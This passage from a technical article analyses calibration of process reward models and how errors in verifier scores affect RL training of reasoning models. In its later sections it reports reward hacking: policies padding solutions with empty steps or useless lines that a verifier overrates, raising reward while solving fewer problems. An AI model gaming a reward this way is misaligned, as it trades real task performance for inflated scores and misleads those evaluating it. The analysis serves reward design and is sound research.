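The AIME improvement is less impressive when compared with giving every prefix the same score. If the average success rate from these prefixes is close to the model's accuracy of 8.9%, a constant score of 0.089 would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of at most 0.081, because success rates between 0 and 1 with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m). The corrected verifier's Brier score was 0.072. It was not trained on any AIME problems, so it did learn to recognise problems on which this model usually fails. That is useful, but a training reward also has to distinguish good attempts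 at a hard problem from bad ones, and these figures are weak evidence that the verifier can.

The ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B has the same explanation. The model solves almost no AIME problems, so a verifier can get a very low ECE by scoring nearly everything close to zero. When Park and colleagues gave every bin equal weight, regardless of how many prefixes it held, the error for this model after correction was 0.131. By that measure, the correction made calibration slightly worse for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, raising the error from 0.098 to 0.123. This comparison may not be reliable, though, because the paper gives identical values for the two measures on MATH500 before correction for all six models, which would be an odd coincidence.

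### How much of the error is target mismatch

The Qwen team trained this verifier to find wrong steps, but Park and colleagues treat its score as the probability of success. If Qwen-2.5-7B solves an AIME problem 9% of the time, a perfect judge of step correctness would still give a correct first step a score of 1, which would count as an overestimate of 0.91 when compared with rollouts.

The team's experiment with adaptive sampling shows how far this can go. The number of attempts needed to get at least one correct solution with probability C, when each attempt succeeds with probability p, is

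N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

At C = 0.99, two attempts are enough if p is 0.9, but 44 are needed if p is 0.1. Park and colleagues used the verifier to estimate p from the problem alone, before the model wrote any steps, and capped N at 64. With the original scores, the method drew an average of 1.04 solutions per MATH500 problem for each of the six models. A single attempt is enough only if the score is at least 0.99, so the verifier must have scored nearly every problem that high. Such scores are far too high as estimates of success for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves 22.6% of these problems, though they make some sense as scores for step correctness, because a solution with no steps contains no wrong step.

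Picking the best of 64 solutions gave that model an accuracy of 47.6%. With adaptive sampling, correcting the scores raised its accuracy from 22.8%, about the same as a single attempt, to 46.2%. Adaptive sampling with the corrected scores used 64% of the full budget.

Target mismatch doesn't explain all of the optimism. Park and colleagues repeated the test with a verifier trained on Math-Shepherd, whose labels come from rollouts. Its original scores led to about 5.5 solutions per MATH500 problem and 7.7 per AIME problem. These numbers are less extreme, but still far below the roughly 41 solutions per problem based on its corrected scores with Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500. Optimistic rollout labels and a stronger completer could both have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects. To isolate the mismatch, a designer would have to test the same scores against both step-correctness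 labels and rollouts. If the scores match the labels but not the rollouts, the verifier is measuring step correctness as intended, and the error comes from using its scores to predict rollout success.

Better calibration did not mean better selection, either. A third verifier, ReasonEval-7B, had the best-calibrated original scores of the three. Yet using it to choose one of 64 solutions by R1-Llama-8B lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 67.3% for a single attempt to 53.0%. Using the poorly calibrated Qwen verifier raised accuracy to 82.4%. Selection depends only on how the scores rank the solutions, and some training updates also depend only on ranking.

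### Quantile regression and temperature scaling

Park and colleagues corrected the scores with quantile regression. An ordinary regression predicts roughly the average success rate of similar-looking prefixes. That is too high for many of them, which matters when the score decides how many attempts to make. Quantile regression instead predicts a level that a chosen share of the true success rates fall below. For a share β, a predicted level r and a measured success rate p, the loss is

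β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, a prediction 0.2 too high has a loss of 0.18 and one 0.2 too low has a loss of 0.02, so training pushes the prediction down. Let F(r) be the share of similar prefixes whose success rate is below the prediction r. Raising r by a small amount ε adds (1 − β)F(r)ε to the average loss through the prefixes it overestimates, and removes β(1 − F(r))ε through the rest. The net change is (F(r) − β)ε, which is zero when F(r) = β, so the prediction settles where 10% of the success rates lie below it.

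The team replaced the verifier's output layer with three outputs, for β = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and lightly fine-tuned the layers beneath. The ECE figures above use the middle output, the median, while adaptive sampling used the lowest as a cautious estimate. At 20 steps per solution, the calibration data for one model would take 500 × 8 × 20 × 8 = 640,000 completions, and each further model would need its own data.

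Temperature scaling takes much less compute. It converts each score to log-odds z, divides by a single number T, and converts back to get r = σ(z/T), where σ is the logistic function. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, so T = 2 turns it into 0.75 and T = 4 into 0.63. The result stays above 0.5 however large T is, so if the verifier gives 0.9 to AIME prefixes from which the model succeeds 10% of the time, no temperature can correct the score.

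Isotonic regression and histogram binning are more flexible and can move 0.9 to any value. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from scores to success rates, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. But they, too, use only the score. If a score of 0.9 goes with a success rate of 0.85 on MATH problems and 0.10 on AIME problems, a correction fitted on MATH will return about 0.85 for both. All three methods did poorly on AIME in Park and colleagues' tests, although they often helped with weak models whose scores were too high nearly everywhere. Quantile regression did better because the fine-tuned network also takes in the problem and the steps, so it can correct the same score to different values.

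Quantile regression learns each output separately, so for some prefixes the 90% level can come out lower than the 50% level, which is impossible for true quantiles. The designer must also choose the levels before training. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with optimal transport, a method for turning one probability distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. In one dimension, the optimal way is to match values in order from lowest to highest, which yields the whole quantile function at once. The paper's network learns this function from the verifier's internal representation of a prefix, and its design guarantees that higher levels never get lower predictions. Ma and colleagues report better Brier scores and ECE than quantile regression, but only for verifiers that already rank solutions reliably.

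### The same verifier with another policy

On MATH500, with the same problems and verifier, the original ECE ranged from 0.098 to 0.279 depending on which model wrote and finished the solutions. The verifier's input doesn't identify the model that will continue from a prefix, so its score must be wrong for at least some models.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let π₁ be the policy whose rollouts supplied the labels and π₂ the policy that now uses the verifier. Subtracting and adding the old policy's success probability gives

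r(s) − q₂(s) = [r(s) − q₁(s)] + [q₁(s) − q₂(s)]

The left side is the total error for the new policy. The first bracket is the verifier's error for the old policy, and the second is the change in success probability between the two policies. Suppose the verifier scores a prefix 0.65 and the old policy succeeds from it 60% of the time. The table shows how the total error divides between the two brackets for three new policies.

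| New policy's success rate | Verifier's error for old policy | Policy change | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| 0.60 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.85 | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

In the first row, a perfect verifier for the old policy would still be 0.30 too high for the new policy. Fresh rollouts from the new policy can remove this part of the error, but more labels from the old one can't.

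Qiao and colleagues focused on the first row, where a strong model supplies the labels and a weaker one uses the verifier. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the last row. As the policy improves, its chance of success from a given prefix rises, and a verifier that predicts this chance starts to underestimate it. One run could cover all three rows if a small policy starts training with labels from a stronger model. A calibration test halfway through might then find almost no error, even though the verifier overestimated the chance of success earlier and will underestimate it later.

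The split applies to one prefix at a time, but training also changes which prefixes the policy writes, and the verifier's own error may be larger on the new ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a case from verifiers that judge whole answers without a reference solution. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The verifier also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

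A designer can measure both brackets before training by finishing the same prefixes with the old and the new policy. With 16 rollouts from each policy, the success rate for one prefix has a standard deviation of up to 0.125. Averaging over 500 prefixes reduces the error in the average policy change to below 0.01 and takes 16,000 completions. The prefixes should come from the new policy and from the problems it will train on, including the hard ones. If the verifier estimates step correctness, the first bracket includes both the target mismatch and the prediction error.

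### A correction that leans towards low scores

Qiao and colleagues propose BayesianPRM, a method for addressing both parts of the error. It puts 20 small scoring networks, or heads, on top of one shared 8-billion-parameter model. Each head has a different fixed random component, which keeps the heads from learning the same function. The final score is a weighted average of the 20 scores, and the method sets the weights for each prefix in two stages.

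The first stage favours heads that are reliable on similar prefixes. If K of N rollouts from a prefix succeeded, the likelihood of that result under a head's score r is proportional to rᴷ(1 − r)ᴺ⁻ᴷ. For 4 successes in 16 rollouts, the likelihood is about eight times as high for a score of 0.25 as for a score of 0.5. Rollouts are not available for new prefixes, so another network learns from held-out data to predict which heads should get more weight.

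The second stage is meant to correct for the change of policy. It multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is the head's score, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if three heads have equal weights and scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the multipliers are in the ratio 1 : 0.135 : 0.018, and the weighted average score falls from 0.60 to 0.51.

The correction takes a weighted average of the three heads' predictions, which lowers the score but uses no information about the new policy. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest member, so if the new policy succeeds 30% of the time and all three heads predict more than that, no choice of weights gives the right answer. The size of the correction depends on how much the heads disagree, which may have little to do with how much weaker the new policy is. If the policy has improved, the correction moves the score in the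 wrong direction. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method only lowers scores and suits cases where overestimates dominate.

The tests used four benchmarks of problems with images, most of them mathematical, and took 16 rollouts from each prefix. Compared with a standard verifier, BayesianPRM reduced the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 and the Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173. In a second comparison, every method could also use a separate calibration set with rollouts from InternVL3-8B, the model whose solutions the verifiers were scoring.

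| Method | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.290 | 0.260 | 54.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.280 | 0.237 | 55.1% |
| Histogram binning | 0.297 | 0.279 | 54.4% |
| Quantile regression | 0.187 | 0.167 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.126 | 0.123 | 56.8% |

The methods rank in the same order as in Park and colleagues' results, though the problems and base model are different. BayesianPRM improved calibration much more than selection. Its ECE was less than half that of temperature scaling, and it picked a correct solution about 2 percentage points more often. In the main experiment, a plain average of the 20 heads without either stage reached 55.4%, compared with 56.5% for the full method. The results come from three training seeds, and accuracy on a single benchmark often varied by half a point or more between them.

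### Does better calibration train a better policy?

Park, Ma, Qiao and their colleagues all tested selection or search with a fixed model. No published experiment appears to have compared policies trained on the same process verifier before and after its recalibration, with everything else unchanged. The benefit of calibration for training is therefore still inferred from how the updates work.

The closest experiment is in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* by Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), who work for FuturixAI, which built the reward model they tested. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 updates on MATH problems and changed only the reward between runs. Their reward model is a language model of about 26 billion parameters with an added output layer. It estimates the probability that a final answer is correct without using the known answer. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled solutions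 from other models, using a version of temperature scaling that also shifts the log-odds, and then left it fixed.

Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with this reward, and to 76.9% with a reward based on checking against the known answers. A random reward added only 0.65 points, so the gain did not come just from running reinforcement learning. This control matters because other researchers have found that random rewards can improve Qwen models.

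Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained with a conventional judge, which used the same underlying model and prompt but took its probability from the model's next-word predictions. On the 25,600 solutions that the policy wrote during training, the ECE was 0.074 for their reward and 0.141 for the conventional judge. The comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration, because both rewards had gone through the same calibration procedure and the new one also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often at every level of difficulty. Any difference between the trained policies could therefore come from the ranking. One hypothesis in the paper combines an advantage over the conventional judge with a claim about hard problems, and Agnihotri and Kapoor rate it as only partly supported. The comparison also provides little evidence about step scores, because both rewards scored whole answers.

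A second run used 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The reward was no longer calibrated on these problems. Its average probability was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. A correction with two fixed numbers can't adapt to harder problems, and Park and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they applied temperature scaling to AIME. Training on the reward still improved MATH500 accuracy by 1.9 points, to 74.1%, at least over a short run. Training on the answer check reached 75.3%, but the difference between the two is too small to be statistically significant.

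A fairly simple, direct test would fit an increasing function from one process verifier's scores to the policy's success rates, keeping the steps in the same order. It would then train the same policy on the original and the corrected scores, with several seeds, and compare how many held-out problems the policy solves. Because both sets of scores would rank individual steps identically, any reliable difference would have to come from the size of the scores and the gaps between them.

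## How errors in the scores change the policy update

Subtracting the group's mean score cancels an error that raises every solution's score by the same amount. Whether other errors matter depends on how the training method uses the scores.

### Errors in whole-solution scores

Suppose the verifier gives each solution one score r, and a miscalibrated version of it gives a × r + b, with a positive. The group's mean becomes a × mean + b, and its standard deviation becomes a × the old one. The advantage is then

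(a rᵢ + b − a × mean − b) / (a × standard deviation) = Aᵢ

so neither a nor b has any effect. The earlier group with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 had advantages of +1.46, +0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. Halving the scores and adding 0.4 gives 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, with exactly the same advantages.

GRPO compares only solutions to the same problem, so a and b can even differ between problems. A verifier that overestimates every attempt at a hard problem by 0.3 and every attempt at an easy one by 0.05 trains the policy just as a calibrated verifier would. The large calibration errors on AIME are therefore less alarming for training than they look, although the published figures don't show how much of the error is the same for all attempts at a problem.

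However, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, about as large as those of a group with widely spread scores. GRPO therefore makes a full-size update even if the small differences are noise. Gupta and Joshi note that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Without it, near-ties have little effect, and multiplying all the scores by a constant acts like changing the learning rate.

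Beam search keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, so, as Park and colleagues point out, it depends only on ranking, like best-of-N selection. GRPO also depends on the spacing between scores. Cubing the four scores gives 0.729, 0.216, 0.027 and 0.008, which keeps their order but puts the second solution below the mean and changes its advantage from +0.37 to −0.10. A designer who trusts only the ranking could train on the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead. The advantages would then be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whatever the spacing of the scores, but a near-tie would be treated like a large gap.

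### The same error on every step

When step scores are added up, an otherwise harmless constant overestimate rewards longer solutions. If each score is 0.2 too high, a 5-step solution gains 1.0 and a 15-step solution gains 3.0, so the error favors the longer one by 2.0.

Errors in the scores can be larger than any real difference between solutions. Suppose the verifier scores each step's progress, meaning the change in the policy's chance of solving the problem, and that chance starts at 0.4. The true progress over all steps adds up to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for a correct solution and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 for a wrong one.

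| Solution | True total | Total with 0.2 extra per step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5 steps | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Wrong, 15 steps | −0.4 | 2.6 |

In a group of these two solutions, GRPO would now reinforce the wrong one. A pessimistic verifier instead favours short solutions, whether or not they are right.

Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards largely avoid this problem, because an excess of 0.2 in two successive predictions cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Subtracting the group's average step score before summing the steps also removes a constant excess, but subtracting the average total after summing does not. Scoring each solution by its mean or lowest step score works too, because the excess is then the same for every solution and GRPO removes it.

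### Thresholds and combined rewards

A threshold makes the level of the scores matter even for whole solutions. With a pass mark of 0.5, the group with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 gets rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the second solution has an advantage of +1. If the verifier scored each solution 0.15 too high, the corrected scores are 0.75, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the first solution then passes, and the second has an advantage of −0.58. Normalisation can't undo this error because the threshold has already discarded the original scores.

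When the reward is an outcome check plus the score, the scale of the scores can change which solution gets the higher reward. Suppose the outcome check gives 1 to a correct solution and 0 to a wrong one, and the correct solution scores 0.3 while the wrong one scores 0.9. The correct solution gets the higher reward, 1.3 against 0.9. Doubling every score reverses the order, to 1.6 against 1.8. Adding a constant to every whole-solution score would still have no effect, because both rewards would rise equally.

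If the reward is instead the outcome multiplied by the score, the update depends on the level of the scores but not on their scale. For example, two correct solutions with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and two wrong solutions get rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0, so both correct solutions are above the mean of 0.35. Lowering every score by 0.4 changes the rewards to 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. The second correct solution is now below the mean of 0.15, so the update makes it less likely.

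The table shows whether each change to the verifier's scores can alter the result. All the training rewards in it go through group normalisation.

| Use of the scores | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive constant | Other changes that keep the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | No | No | No |
| Whole-solution score | No | No | Yes |
| Sum of step scores | Yes | No | Yes |
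| Pass/fail threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome plus whole-solution score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome times whole-solution score | Yes | No | Yes |

Most of these uses don't require full calibration. A threshold needs accurate probabilities near the pass mark. A sum of step scores needs the right zero point, and an additive mixture needs the right scale. A whole-solution score needs only the correct relative spacing between solutions to the same problem.

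### Random errors on a pass/fail reward

Suppose a verifier only passes or fails a solution. Let ρ₀ be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that pass, and ρ₁ its false-negative rate, the share of correct solutions that fail. Write R\* for the true reward, 1 or 0, and R̃ for the reward the verifier gives. A wrong solution then has an expected reward of ρ₀ and a correct one 1 − ρ₁. A single formula covers both cases:

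E[R̃ | R\*] = ρ₀ + J R\*, where J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the pass rate for correct solutions minus the pass rate for wrong ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, correct solutions pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so J is 0.7.

If the errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing but whether the solution is correct, this formula carries over to the policy gradient:

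E[R̃ ∇ log π] = ρ₀ E[∇ log π] + J E[R\* ∇ log π]

The first term on the right is zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not bias the update. The average update therefore has the correct direction and 70% of its proper size, even when most of the reward goes to wrong solutions. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, correct solutions that pass make up 4.5% of all solutions, and wrong solutions that pass make up 19%. About four in five rewarded solutions are wrong, but the average update still favours correct solutions because each is more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one.

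In the model from Rad, Filom and colleagues' *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the policy learns if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets steadily worse if it is negative. A positive J below 1 slows learning without changing where it ends, so J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many training steps. This result assumes no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Gupta and Joshi point out that with such a penalty, the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so longer training may not make up the difference.

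Normalisation changes the size of the effect. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of correct solutions exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Noise changes both J and the standard deviation. The table gives this gap for error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, assuming large groups.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Gap without errors | Gap with errors | Share of the gap left |
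|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |
| 25% | 2.31 | 1.45 | 63% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |

On average, the update for each problem still points in the correct direction, but hard problems lose almost two-thirds of their signal, while medium ones lose less than a third. Random errors therefore shift training away from the problems that the policy rarely solves.

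Errors in the scores also cause updates when every attempt in a group is wrong, where a perfect check would cause none. With a false-positive rate of 0.2, at least one attempt passes in 83% of groups of eight wrong attempts, and GRPO reinforces the ones that pass. These updates cancel on average, but they make training noisier.

False positives and false negatives can have different effects at the same J. On a problem solved 20% of the time with a J of 0.7, the gap is 2.02 if all the errors are false negatives and 1.41 if they are all false positives. On a problem solved 80% of the time, the two figures swap. This may help explain why Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful in their programming experiments, where even the policies trained on error-free scores solved only about a fifth of the problems.

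### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows the error rates, the formula for the expected reward can be solved for the true one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to use this. Their backward correction replaces each reward with

R̂ = (R̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Suppose a verifier passes 20% of wrong solutions and fails 10% of correct ones. The corrected reward is then 1.143 for a pass and −0.286 for a fail. A correct solution passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1. A wrong solution averages 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0. The correction requires both error rates, and it magnifies noise when J, which is 1 minus the sum of those rates, is small. For example, if the verifier passes 50% of wrong solutions and fails 40% of correct ones,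 a pass counts as +5 and a fail as −5.

The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies ∇ log π by ρ₁ for a pass and by ρ₁ − 1 for a fail, which gives +0.1 and −0.9 in the example. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for a correct solution and 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, the update only pushes the policy away from wrong solutions, which makes correct ones more likely because probabilities must sum to 1.

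Ordinary group normalisation cancels both corrections. A pass/fail reward has only two values, and each correction replaces them with two others in the same order. One pass and three fails therefore give advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 with or without the correction. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues skip the division by the group's standard deviation, and for the forward correction they also skip subtracting the group mean.

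One way to estimate the false-negative rate, the share of correct solutions that a rule-based checker rejects, is to send about a tenth of the rejected solutions to a small language model, TinyV. Suppose the checker passes 400 of 1,000 solutions and rejects 600. If TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it receives, then about 100 of the 600 rejected solutions were correct, and the estimated rate is 100/(400 + 100) = 0.2. This assumes that the checker passes no wrong answers and that TinyV's judgments are correct.

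The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the "appeals" runs, the solutions that TinyV overturned also received their reward.

| Model | Before training | Rule checker | Rule checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
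| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule checker alone. When the policy had eight attempts at each problem, the corrected runs did slightly worse than the rule checker for two of the four models.

Correcting the error rate may not have produced these gains. With constant error rates, the uncorrected reward already gives the policy update the right average direction on each problem, and the forward correction only subtracts a constant from that reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant does not change the average of a plain policy gradient, and they attribute its effect in practice to small batches, clipping and the penalty for drift. In their test with an actual false-negative rate of 0.2, setting the rate assumed by the forward correction anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 made little difference. The corrected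 runs also used different normalisation from the uncorrected ones, and no run changed the normalisation alone. Appeals without the correction reduced accuracy for three of the four models, which is surprising if false negatives were the main problem, though TinyV may have accepted some wrong answers.

A test with artificial errors raises the same doubt. The false-negative rate was 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others, and the false-positive rate was 0.2 for all of them. Uncorrected training reduced average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively. Since J was at least 0.35 for every format, the errors should have slowed learning rather than reduced accuracy. Something else in the training set-up may have hurt the uncorrected runs.

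*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) tested a similar method with artificial errors and with real reward models, estimating their error rates on held-out data. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics with the real models. They also note that restoring GRPO's usual clipping improved the uncorrected runs by about 6 points, so part of the apparent harm from noise came from omitting clipping.

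The backward correction has a clearer purpose for step scores. Suppose a verifier passes each wrong step 20% of the time and the reward counts the passes. Fifteen wrong steps then receive 3.0 on average and five receive 1.0, the same spurious lead of 2.0 as before. Subtracting the false-positive rate from every step's reward removes this lead. Cai and colleagues give formulas for applying both corrections to steps, but their experiments use final answers. When applied to steps, the backward correction would give each correct step an average reward of 1, even if the step is useless. The forward correction would give no reward for a correct step and a penalty of J for a wrong one, so a policy could avoid penalties by writing very little.

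### Errors that the policy can influence

All of this assumes the errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the problem or on something in the solution, such as a keyword. If a feature of the solution triggers the error, the policy can learn to produce that feature more often.

For example, suppose the policy can write plain solutions or pad them with true but useless lines such as "x is a number", and the verifier scores those lines too highly.

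| Style | Solutions that are correct | Correct solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 90% | 5% |
| Padded | 20% | 90% | 60% |

The expected rewards are

Plain: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305

Padded: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.66

Padding makes the policy worse at the task and more than doubles its reward, so training favours it.

A test before training would hardly reveal this. If 1% of solutions are padded, then about 701 out of 1,000 solutions are wrong, of which 693 are plain and 8 are padded. About 35 of the plain ones and 5 of the padded ones pass, so the measured false-positive rate is 39.5/701, or about 5.6%, and J is 0.84. The next table shows what happens as padding becomes more common, with everything else unchanged.

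| Share of solutions padded | Problems solved | Average reward | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.9% | 0.31 | 5.6% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 29.0% | 0.34 | 11.2% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 25.0% | 0.48 | 34.3% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 20.0% | 0.66 | 60.0% | 0.30 |

The reward doubles while the success rate falls by a third, and J is positive throughout. A positive J means that correct solutions pass more often than wrong ones, but the style with the higher reward can still solve fewer problems. Calibration at the start of training doesn't rule this out either. At that point, 87% of the solutions that pass are correct, so a verifier that attached a probability of 0.87 to each pass would be calibrated. Once every solution is padded, only 27% of passes are correct.

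The backward correction fails here even with accurately measured error rates. Using rates of 0.056 and 0.1, it widens the gap, changing the expected rewards to 0.29 for plain solutions and 0.72 for padded ones. Cai and colleagues describe the remaining error as a covariance between the correction's weights and ∇ log π among solutions with the same true reward. In this example, the wrong solutions that pass are disproportionately padded, so the update makes padding more likely. Using separate error rates for each style would restore the true values of 0.30 and 0.20, but the designer would first have to suspect padding and then estimate its false-positive rate from about eight wrong padded solutions per thousand. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either published correction against a false positive that the policy could exploit. They also report that the forward correction failed, even with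 the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes.

The calculation shows which style the reward favours at the start, but padding may not become dominant. Plain solutions also improve during training, because correct ones pass far more often than wrong ones. If padded solutions keep succeeding 20% of the time, plain ones get a higher average reward once their success rate exceeds 72%, since 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.72 is about 0.66, the average for padded solutions. Padding is therefore a greater danger on hard problems, where the policy may never reach that rate. In runs with artificial triggers, Egashira and colleagues found that common triggers associated with worse solutions caused collapse, while rare ones often faded. A policy that starts with 1% padding might therefore avoid collapse.

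In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), naturally occurring false positives from weak unit tests did not spread during training. The tests passed some wrong programs, though J remained positive. The share of false positives fell in one group of runs and stayed flat in the other two. Close to half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks where an analysis of the tests could have predicted the problem. A bug that one task's tests miss may go unrewarded on the next task, whereas padding that raises a learned verifier's score can be rewarded on every problem.

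## Turning step scores into a training reward

The formula that combines step scores into a reward determines whether the policy gains most from writing good steps, writing many steps or stopping early.

### Three solutions and four formulas

Suppose the policy writes three solutions to the fraction problem.

- A is correct and has three steps, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9.
- B is wrong and has eight steps, which score 0.9 each.
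- C is wrong and consists of one empty remark, "Let's work carefully", which scores 0.95.

The verifier missed the mistakes in B. Its score for C is defensible if it is meant to measure whether each step is correct, since the remark contains no error.

Write r(1), …, r(K) for the scores of a solution with K steps. Four formulas turn them into a total:

- Sum: r(1) + r(2) + … + r(K).
- Minimum: the lowest of the K scores.
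- Clip: the sum of min(r(k) − η, 0) over all steps, where η is a threshold. A step at or above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it costs the difference.
- Delta: step k earns r(k) − r(k+1). The step before the last earns its own score, r(K−1), and the last step earns nothing.

The table applies them to the three solutions, with a threshold of 0.9 for Clip. The last column adds an outcome reward of 1 to A for its correct answer.

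| Formula | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | A with outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 7.2 | 0.95 | 3.6 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| Clip | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |

Under Delta, A's steps earn 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, then 0.8, then 0. The middle score cancels in the sum, as middle scores do in longer solutions, so the total for any solution with more than one step is its first step's score. C's only step is also its last, so it earns nothing.

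No formula ranks A above both other solutions when only the step scores are used. When the outcome reward is included, every formula except the sum ranks A first. In a GRPO group of these three solutions, the sum gives advantages of −0.12 for A, +1.28 for B and −1.16 for C, so the update makes A, the correct solution, slightly less likely. The minimum gives +1.41 for A, −0.77 for B and −0.65 for C.

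The outcome reward is sure to rank every correct solution above every wrong one only if it is larger than the range of the step reward. The minimum step score lies between 0 and 1, so any outcome reward above 1 is enough. No fixed outcome reward is enough for a sum, because each added step can raise it. With an outcome reward of 5, A leads B by 7.6 to 7.2, but a ninth step at 0.9 would put B ahead. Clip puts an upper limit on the total but no lower limit. A correct solution with twelve steps at 0.8 gets −1.2, and adding an outcome reward of 1 still leaves it behind C.

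### A policy that multiplied its steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed how a policy behaves when step scores are summed into its reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO that uses a second network as its baseline. The reward was 5 for a correct answer plus the verifier's score for each step. In the verifier's training data, a step was labelled correct if any of eight rollouts from it succeeded, a rule that tends to produce optimistic scores.

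The policy learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with headings such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later wrote steps containing only the word "ready" or "nothing". The step scores and outcome reward gave this solution a return of 146.42, so a correct answer could have contributed only about 3% of it.

The verifier had given the worst of these steps low scores, 0.12 for "ready" and 0.13 for "nothing". But when the reward is a sum of step scores, any step that scores above zero increases it. A more accurate verifier that gave such steps 0.01 would have slowed the exploitation without removing the incentive to add them.

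The table gives accuracy on the MATH test problems. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, while sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Outcome only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Outcome and sum, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Outcome and normalised scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
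| Outcome and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Outcome and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Normalising the step scores only delayed the failure. Greedy accuracy was still 29.7% after two epochs, close to the outcome-only result, but it later fell to 12.4%.

Clip and Delta kept training stable but gave little improvement over the outcome reward alone. Gao and colleagues applied both together to six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with outcome-only training, greedy accuracy on MATH changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points, and sampled accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The rise in sampled accuracy across all six models is some evidence of a real gain, though the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

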